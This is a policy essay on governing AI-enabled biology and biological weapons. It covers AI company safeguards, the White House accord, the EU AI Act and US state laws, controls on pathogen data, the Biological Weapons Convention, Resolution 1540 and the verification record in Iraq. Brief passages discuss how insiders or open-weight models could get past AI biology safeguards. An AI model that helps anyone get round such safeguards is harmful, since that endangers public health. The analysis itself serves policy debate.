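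Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks most biology research tasks, passing the request to an older model. Mythos 5.2 has looser biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for access through a verification programme for life scientists. Like the customer check in synthesis screening, this verification is weak against insiders. The five cases from September all involved scientists, and a check of professional credentials alone might have approved them.

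### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

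An outside audit could still work better than a company checking its own safety framework. If an auditor had compared the promised safeguards with the systems actually running, the classifier gap might have lasted only weeks. But the auditor would have needed to examine biology specifically and have access to internal records, and a company that disliked the findings could leave the accord without a legal penalty.

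Britain has focused on research and testing. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to develop medicines and vaccines and work on ways to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A government that can test models itself does not have to rely on the results developers report. However, the size of the companies' contribution could compromise the lab's independence, since it may need to criticise the firms that provide much of its money.

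### The EU AI Act and the state laws

The European Union's AI Act has the most legal force. It places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

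The Act itself contains little about biology. The detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must examine, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means.

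Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. So Anthropic is still bound in Europe by a version of the promise it dropped from its own framework. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge poor criteria, but it has had the power to issue fines for less than four months.

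In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns.

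California's law makes voluntary frameworks partly enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking the one it has published. But the developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment without breaching this law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

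| Rule | Whom it reaches | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company that wrote it | The company and testers it invites | Reputation |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An external auditor and a board committee | Reputation and political favour |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
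| California's law | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | State officials and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of the same turnover. A fine that small will hardly influence a decision about a major release, though a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might. State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

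All these laws mainly govern what developers do before and after releasing a model. None sets separate duties for biological design tools.

### The models that these rules miss

Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail and classified some as potentially dangerous. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source. The survey found no link between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests developers were not generally restricting the riskier ones.

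Thresholds based on computing power miss most of these tools. Evo 2, which researchers at the nonprofit Arc Institute and several universities released in 2025, is among the largest. It has about 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of training units:

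6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴.

Evo 2's training compute was about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's threshold. The Arc Institute also has far less than $500 million in sales. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can produce language, or images or video from text, but Evo 2 produces DNA sequences. The EU's AI Act also exempts models that developers create and use solely for scientific research.

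Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for biology, as the US government once did. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold about twentyfold. But companies only had to report such models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

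A lower computing-power threshold would still be a poor measure of danger. Hindustan Times points out that a relatively small model can design new bacteriophages if its developers refine it on detailed genomic or structural data. A threshold low enough to catch every such model would also catch many harmless ones, and universities would have to file reports on software that predicts the shape of plant proteins. Computing power works reasonably well for general-purpose models because it roughly tracks their overall ability, but for specialised models the training data matters more.

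Chan and colleagues found no published study in which an AI design tool produced a new human pathogen and researchers then confirmed in the laboratory that it worked. The closest result was 16 working bacteriophages, all based on one well-studied phage. Anyone who wants to use a design must also make it, so synthesis screening still applies, provided the software can recognise unfamiliar sequences.

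Until recently, these tools also required specialist skill, but frontier models can increasingly operate them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with other software, could handle the first steps of using such tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can now run some design work by themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before.

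The rules on frontier models have some indirect influence over design tools, because a novice who needs Claude to operate one must first get past Claude's safeguards. Those safeguards don't constrain an expert who can operate the tool unaided, or anyone who uses a capable agent outside its developer's control.

Open-weight models make that last possibility realistic, because their developers publish the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties still apply to large open-weight models, and so does California's law if the developer is big enough. But most of the tools these rules rely on stop working after release. The developer cannot see what users ask, close an account, verify a scientist's employer or withdraw a model that turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. David Heslop, an Australian public health researcher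 cited by Zaobao, therefore regards company safeguards as only a first line of defence and wants governments to control laboratory materials and equipment as well.

Publishing weights also has benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model, hospitals can run it without sending patient data to an outside company, and scientists in poorer countries can use it without paying for each question. A general ban would give up these benefits to prevent a harm that nobody has yet traced to an open model. A narrower approach would leave most models open and restrict the data that could make a few of them dangerous.

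### Graded access to pathogen data

Some developers have already left hazardous data out of training. Evo 2 was trained without viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and it performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, showed a similar decline when viral proteins were removed from its training data. A later test found that the exclusion in Evo 2 did not provide lasting protection, which is unsurprising while the missing data remain public.

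In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling biological data before they reach an AI developer. They sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most of biology | Open |
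| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure facility |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

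At the upper levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their software to a protected computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, through a system called OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model in such an environment would need far more computing power, and the trained model might have to stay inside, because it would contain much of what could be learned from the data.

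Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics. The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, but they would apply to every scientist, publicly funded or not. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a neutral body. The proposal addresses several complaints about US grant policy, which does not bind companies without federal funds and places few restrictions on designing biological agents on a computer.

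Many biologists will dislike restrictions on access to data. Open databases let scientists check one another's work and combine results from hundreds of laboratories, and the rapid sharing of viral genomes allowed companies to begin designing COVID-19 vaccines within days. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that openness should remain the norm, and they would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But sharing may be most valuable before anyone recognises that an outbreak is significant, and a laboratory that has just found an unusual virus should not have to wait for a committee before sharing its data.

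Delays are also common with controlled data. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals that are hard to appeal. GISAID, the main database for flu and COVID-19 sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. It has persuaded many countries to share data they might otherwise have withheld, but some researchers have complained of losing access without a clear explanation. A guaranteed deadline would help only if the board had enough staff to meet it.

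Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the scientific case for the levels is incomplete. They assume that a model's most hazardous abilities depend on measurements of how a virus behaves as well as on its genetic sequence, but some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this well, controls at the upper levels will achieve less, and regulators may feel pressure to restrict sequences that public health laboratories share every day.

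The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies on dual-use research for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", a phrase people interpret differently, but their own levels depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They leave the board to replace the phrase with lists of viral families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Such lists would be easier to apply but would need constant revision.

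It would make sense to start with rules on new data at levels 3 and 4. Few laboratories produce such data, the measurements are expensive to repeat, and most biologists would never need them. Rules on new level 1 data would affect far more people and achieve less, because enormous numbers of viral sequences are already public and would remain so. Even rules limited to levels 3 and 4 would need support abroad, since a laboratory in a country without them could publish the same kind of measurements openly.

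## What the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 require

A government can license laboratories on its own territory but has no power over those in other countries. To restrain those laboratories, it needs other governments to agree, and the strongest form of agreement is a treaty.

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it. A government normally signs first, to show that it intends to join, and ratifies later, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty's duties apply in full only after ratification. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 and made biological weapons in the 1980s, but did not ratify until 1991, when the ceasefire terms after the Gulf War required it to. When it made the weapons, it had only a signatory's vaguer duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, though people often list it among the states that broke the Convention.

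If a state breaks a treaty, enforcement is left to other states, which can protest, restrict trade or cut off cooperation, and to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Weapons treaties bind states rather than people, so a scientist who makes a biological weapon in a garage commits a crime only if national law makes it one.

The BWC has 15 articles. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), summarises them. The six in this table contain most of the treaty's requirements.

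| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| I | Members must never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons |
| III | Members must not transfer such weapons or help anyone to get them |
| IV | Members must take the national measures needed to ban and prevent them |
| V | Members must consult one another to solve problems |
| VI | A member may ask the Security Council to investigate a breach, and all must cooperate if it does |
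| X | Members must share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible |

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned using biological weapons in war, but not making them. Many countries joined on the understanding that they could strike back in kind, so they could lawfully build stockpiles for that purpose until the BWC outlawed stockpiling.

### A ban defined by purpose

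Article I of the Convention forbids states to hold biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of kinds or in amounts that have no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not list specific organisms.

Diplomats settled this wording in 1971, before anyone had joined DNA from two species in a test tube, yet it applies without amendment to an engineered virus, an AI-designed virus or a mirror bacterium if a state wants it as a weapon. By comparison, US officials needed almost five years to take some livestock bacteria off the select agent list. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, who chairs talks on strengthening the Convention, raised recent reports of AI-designed viruses, according to the analyst Richard Guthrie's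 daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The Convention already bans such viruses as weapons, but Meyer feared a gap in governments' ability to understand the technology and prevent its misuse.

This wording is much harder to apply to biodefence. Suppose an army wants to know whether its vaccine would protect soldiers against an enemy's strain of anthrax. It needs a sample of a similar strain, and perhaps an idea of how the enemy would spread it. Its laboratory will then contain much of what a small weapons programme would. Quantity helps to tell the two apart, since testing a vaccine doesn't require tonnes of anthrax, but weapons programmes also start with small amounts.

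In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects of this kind. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small production plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether intelligence agencies would notice one. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly engineered and to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said all three projects were defensive, and nobody has shown that the United States meant to use the results as weapons.

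The anthrax project is the easiest to defend under Article I, because testing a vaccine is protective work. The bomblet is harder to defend, because Article I allows agents and toxins for protective purposes but makes no such exception in its ban on delivery systems. The CIA's lawyers could argue that a copy built for a test was never designed for hostile ends, and a critic could reply that a copy of a weapon's design keeps the purpose of the original. If Iran had been caught with the same three projects, American officials would probably have called them a weapons programme.

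No court or agency is responsible for settling such a dispute, so each state judges its own biodefence work. Members could agree on a list of agents and permitted quantities, which would make some breaches obvious but would also show a state that wanted to cheat what the list didn't cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons by purpose and uses lists only to decide what members must declare and open to inspectors.

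### Sharing biology and controlling it

Articles III and X are in tension because supplying a large fermenter may be part of the peaceful exchange that Article X promises or the help to a weapons programme that Article III forbids, depending on what the buyer does with it. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the treaty's cooperation duties, points out that each state decides for itself what Article X covers and what counts as compliance.

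In practice the exporting country decides whether to allow a transfer, through licensing systems such as those based on the Australia Group's lists. Many developing countries regard refusals as a breach of Article X. At the August 2026 talks, exporters wanted to keep sovereign control over these decisions and importers wanted a way to challenge them. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about limits on transfers only after rewriting it to recall what earlier conferences had said, as Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

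The quarrel over Article X matters for security because the article is much of what the treaty offers a country that never wanted biological weapons. Such a country gains little from the ban itself but may gain a good deal from training, laboratory equipment and help with disease surveillance. Without those, it has less reason to send diplomats to Geneva or fill in forms.

Article IV is meant to extend the ban from governments to the people they govern. Without national measures, a treaty is essentially a declaration of intent, according to CBW Events (2025). South Africa attached the Convention's text to its *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993* (acts.co.za, 1993). Around then, its government was closing Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme it had started in 1981, six years after joining the BWC. Membership had evidently not restrained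 the government, but the new law could at least make it harder for others to repeat the work.

### Four staff and an annual form

The BWC has 189 members, according to UNODA. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190, though both list Comoros and Kiribati as the two states that joined in 2025. Eight states have not joined, according to CBW Events (2025). They include Israel, which has not signed the convention, and Egypt, Somalia and Syria, which have signed but not ratified it.

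A small office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, does the Convention's administrative work, but no international organisation implements the treaty. According to the unit's background paper for a 2025 UN conference, it is part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, and the Convention's members pay for it. In 2022 they decided to increase its staff from three to four. The unit prepares meetings, helps countries to join and collects members' declarations, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or rule that a member has broken the treaty.

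The treaty's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to a UN introduction that a Thai university hosts as *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). That is about $11,000 per member. In March 2017, the American, British and Russian ambassadors in Geneva warned other members that, because of unpaid dues, there was only enough money to extend the staff's contracts until the end of April (Arms Control Law, *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament*, 2017).

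The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2025, 119 delegations attended an annual meeting scheduled for three days. Russia raised the procedural objections that had also blocked the two previous meetings, and the chair closed this one on its first day. BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Governments submitted their statements in writing. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

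Other members besides Russia use consensus in this way. In August 2026 the United States wanted to delete a sentence mentioning the voluntary Tianjin guidelines. China had already softened its wording from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and refused to go further, while Iran proposed "take note".

The annual declarations are the closest the Convention comes to routine reporting. Members agreed on these "confidence-building measures" at a conference in 1986, after they had grown more suspicious of one another's programmes. Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. The treaty does not mention the declarations, so a member that sends none breaks a political commitment but faces no penalty.

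Participation is rising slowly. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, almost five months after the deadline, the support unit had received 108 declarations for that year, from 57 per cent of the members.

Nobody checks whether declarations are true, and the United States had left the three projects of 2001 out of its own. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues write that the system's problems include doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and the fact that many governments let only other members see what they send. Guthrie reports broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to show whether a state complies. Members disagree on the remedy. A shorter form would probably attract more replies with less information, while a longer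 one might put off governments that already struggle to answer.

The form still helps an honest government learn what its own laboratories are doing. To complete it, ministries of health, defence and agriculture that rarely discuss the BWC have to share information, and they may discover work that none of them was supervising.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. It then committed the largest known violation. In the early 1970s, after signing, Soviet leaders expanded their existing weapons programme and set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United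 States, recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too.

The first serious clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the members' first review of the treaty. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found that plausible. An American-led team could not work in the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 the team published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

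Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, did more to expose the rest of the Soviet biological weapons programme than the treaty's procedures did. He defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, seventeen years after the BWC came into force.

No state took the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. A public complaint would still have embarrassed Moscow, but the American and British governments chose to press Mikhail Gorbachev in private, largely because they needed his cooperation in ending the Cold War. After 1991 Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. That was sensible policy, but it meant that those responsible for the worst breach in the treaty's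 history went almost unpunished. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Russia's complaint in 2022

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American help. The United States had funded the laboratories under a programme that began as a way to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet arsenal. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

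Russia began by using Article V, and members met in Geneva in August and September 2022. This was only the second formal meeting under that article. The first, in 1997, considered Cuba's charge that an American aircraft had dropped a crop pest over the island, and ended without a clear finding. The 2022 meeting also ended without one, because members could not reach consensus on whether Ukraine and the United States had answered Russia's charge.

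In October Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI. It proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members, including India, Brazil and Ireland, abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

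Governments had good reasons not to support the proposal. Russia would have sat on a commission judging its own accusation against a country it was invading, and most of the Council was not persuaded by Russia's evidence. But the vote also left the accusation without an independent assessment. Russia continues to raise the subject and wants the annual declarations to cover military biomedical work that members carry out in other countries.

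A well-founded complaint would go through the same procedure. A small country that accused a permanent member of the Council, or one of its close allies, could expect a veto. The drafters chose the Council to handle complaints because it is the only body that can order a state to cooperate, but it is also a political body whose five permanent members can protect themselves.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

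The BWC did not oblige countries outside it to act against terrorists, and some members had never passed the laws that Article IV calls for. The Security Council tried to correct both problems with Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, a few months after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on all UN members without their ratification.

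Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A state must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain them, and it must pass and enforce laws against such attempts. It must also account for dangerous materials, protect them physically and control their export. A "non-state actor" is anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term includes a government scientist who makes a weapon on his own initiative, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins had done.

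The resolution covers more countries than the Convention. Israel, Egypt and Syria must make biological terrorism a crime even though they have not joined the BWC. Some governments disliked having the Security Council impose these rules. Pakistan, then a member, objected to 15 governments legislating for all the others, though it voted for the text. The objection has some merit, because parliaments had to carry out rules they had never debated. But a treaty with the same rules would not have bound the countries that declined to join.

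A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done. More than 180 of the 193 UN members have sent at least one, a far better response than the BWC's declarations have received. But a government may report once and then not update its report for years, and the committee has no inspectors to check whether states apply their laws. After a review in 2016, the Council passed Resolution 2325, which asked states to pay more attention to the main aims of the 2004 resolution, including enforcement, the security of materials and export controls.

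Resolution 1540's wording makes it hard to prove that a state has failed to comply. States must have "appropriate effective" measures, and the Security Council has not defined either word. The United States led the campaign for the resolution and can report a long list of relevant statutes. But it has no general licensing requirement for keeping dangerous microbes, as the Reedley case showed, and lawyers could disagree about whether its measures to account for them are effective.

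The Council has not imposed sanctions on any state just for failing to legislate. It usually offers help instead, such as model laws and training. That approach suits a small country that has no biotechnology industry and has not legislated because it lacks lawyers and other staff. Offering help gives the Council no leverage over a government that ignores a dangerous group on its territory, although the Council could still vote separately to punish that government.

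### How long a binding text takes

Resolution 1540 took effect on the day the Council passed it. The BWC took almost three years from signature to entry into force, which looks quick compared with the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate it, and the World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, but no country can sign it yet.

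Countries cannot sign and ratify the WHO pandemic agreement until they finish an annex to it, according to *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), a WHO announcement reprinted by Africa Global Village. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments in return. They missed the first deadline for finishing the annex, in May 2026.

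Countries disagree mainly about what poorer countries get for their samples. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries object that nobody could then make a company meet its obligations. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. Many poor countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, so they understandably would not want to sign before the terms are settled.

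WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that on 13 November, after another two weeks of talks, governments reaffirmed that they wanted the annex ready for the May 2027 Assembly. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force. If ratification took as long as it did for the BWC, the agreement would bind its first members in spring 2030, more than eight years after the decision to negotiate it. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025 and would not be among them.

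Changes to an existing treaty can be just as slow. The BWC's members hold a major review only about every five years. In August, Meyer urged them to find measures that the 2027 review could put into effect immediately, because anything that needed further preparation might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

### What the ban has achieved

Guthrie calls it an underlying success that biological weapons did not spread the way many people feared, and he gives the BWC much of the credit. No government today admits to having such weapons or claims a right to them, whereas in the 1960s the United States ran an open programme and army officers could discuss germ warfare as a career.

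It is unclear how much of the change is due to the treaty. President Nixon renounced the American programme in 1969, before the BWC existed, partly because his advisers doubted that biological weapons were useful. Such weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that releases them. Many countries might have forgone them even without the treaty. But the Soviet leadership evidently thought them worth an enormous investment, so these drawbacks are unlikely to explain the whole change.

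The norm also makes breaking it less useful and more difficult. A state cannot threaten its enemies with a weapon it denies having, so a secret arsenal is of little use as a deterrent. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme behind a pharmaceutical industry and lie about the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and each person who knew the truth might defect. These difficulties did not stop the programme, but they made cheating harder than an open arms race would have been.

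The Convention has also had more direct legal effects. The British and American criminal bans both use Article I's test of peaceful justification, so prosecutors in the two countries can apply a standard that their governments have also accepted for themselves. The treaty also gives governments a recognised reason to act against one another without waiting for the Security Council. In August 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to three sites of a Russian military research institute, which it linked to a biological weapons programme. The restriction was based on an American intelligence judgement, which Russia rejected. The Convention provides no independent finding that other countries could use to decide who is right.

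## Whether a ban on biological weapons can be verified

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to a treaty is meeting its obligations. The BWC has no procedure for it, and its members have never agreed on exactly what verification covers. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that evidence of a breach will often fall far short of the standard a criminal court would require. Even with inspectors, governments would still have to make a political judgement about compliance.

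Many specialists doubt that inspectors would help at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Work on a weapon looks like work on a vaccine or a defence.
- A programme can be small, and its owners can destroy the stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards.
- Inspectors will therefore miss determined cheats.
- Meanwhile they will learn the commercial and military secrets of honest states.
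- A clean report will make everyone feel safer than they are.

If all of this is true, inspections would do more harm than good. There is some evidence on each point, most of it from the 1990s.

### Twenty-one measures

In 1991 the BWC's members asked the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, usually called VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. Its *Report* (1993) covers 21 possible measures. Some work from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking sales of equipment and taking satellite photographs. Others need access to the site, such as interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and leaving instruments in place.

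The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work, which supports the sceptics' starting point. But they also examined five combinations of measures, and thought some would work better than the individual measures alone. For example, an inspector learns little from seeing a large fermenter, but has reason to ask about it if the government left it out of its declaration. The report cautions, however, that combining measures adds up their weaknesses as well as their strengths, and that some combinations made the weaknesses worse. Many of the measures would also need agreed lists of agents and quantities, which the experts found hard to write.

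Some verification tools have improved a great deal. Revill notes that commercial satellites can now pick out details 30 centimetres across. But there is also much more to monitor. He cites a 2023 count of 51 maximum-containment laboratories in 27 countries, about half of them smaller than a tennis court, and a weapons programme need not use such a laboratory.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to check that it did. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere, question scientists and take samples, and sanctions were to remain in place until the Council was satisfied. Only a country that had just lost a war would accept such terms.

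Iraq at first admitted only to a small programme of military research. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991 and went back repeatedly. Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed, and the equipment could have been used for either feed or weapons. The buildings stood far apart in the desert behind heavy security, which was unusual for an animal feed plant but did not prove that it made weapons.

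The inspectors' breakthrough came from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, while its hospitals used well under a tonne a year. Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

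Inspectors visited the factory over four years without recognising its purpose, and sceptics can reasonably count this as a serious failure. But the inspectors had forced Iraq's main admission before Kamel defected, by comparing what Iraq had bought with what it could plausibly have used. A single building may look innocent even when the programme as a whole does not, because a programme also leaves evidence among its suppliers, staff and accounts.

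Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, but it kept too few records to prove it, and inspectors could never confirm the amounts. In late 2002 a new UN team, UNMOVIC, returned and found no sign of a revived programme in about four months of work. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway, partly because American officials believed an Iraqi defector's story about mobile germ laboratories. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and had abandoned the programme by 1996. The ease of destroying a biological stockpile can help a guilty state, but it also means that a government that has really disarmed may be unable to prove it.

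The claim that small quantities suffice is truer of terrorists than of armies. The Soviet programme was huge, and Iraq produced thousands of litres of anthrax and toxin. An army that wants a reliable weapon has to test it, produce it, load it into a delivery device and train people to use it. Newer equipment may shrink some of those steps, and Revill warns that a modern programme could look very different from past ones.

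### False confidence and false suspicion

Nuclear inspections in Iraq show how verification can create false confidence. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared, as its rules required, and reported nothing amiss. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly pursuing a bomb, partly at the complex where that material was kept. Governments later agreed to give the agency's inspectors wider powers. A biological inspectorate that visited only declared sites could make the same mistake.

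In biology, though, governments have more often suspected too much. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites a study that counted 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. According to the study, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, 3 only considered one, and 18, or about two in five, probably never had one. Without inspections, an innocent government has few ways to clear itself.

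Inspections can also create suspicion, because illicit sites are rare. In an invented example, inspectors assess 5,000 facilities, 5 of which do illicit work. Their method flags 90 per cent of the illicit sites and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the innocent ones:

- true flags: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false flags: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

The inspectors end up with about 254 flags, of which only 4 or 5 are correct, so a government that treated each flag as proof would be wrong about 98% of the time.

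A second check helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. Applied to the flagged sites with the same accuracy, it would leave about 4 true flags and 12 or 13 false ones, so roughly one in four would be right. After a third check, about 85 per cent would be right. This is the argument for combining measures, but it overstates the benefit, because a secretive but lawful biodefence laboratory may fail all three checks for the same reason. Each extra check also clears some guilty sites, and more than a quarter of all guilty sites would pass at least one of the three.

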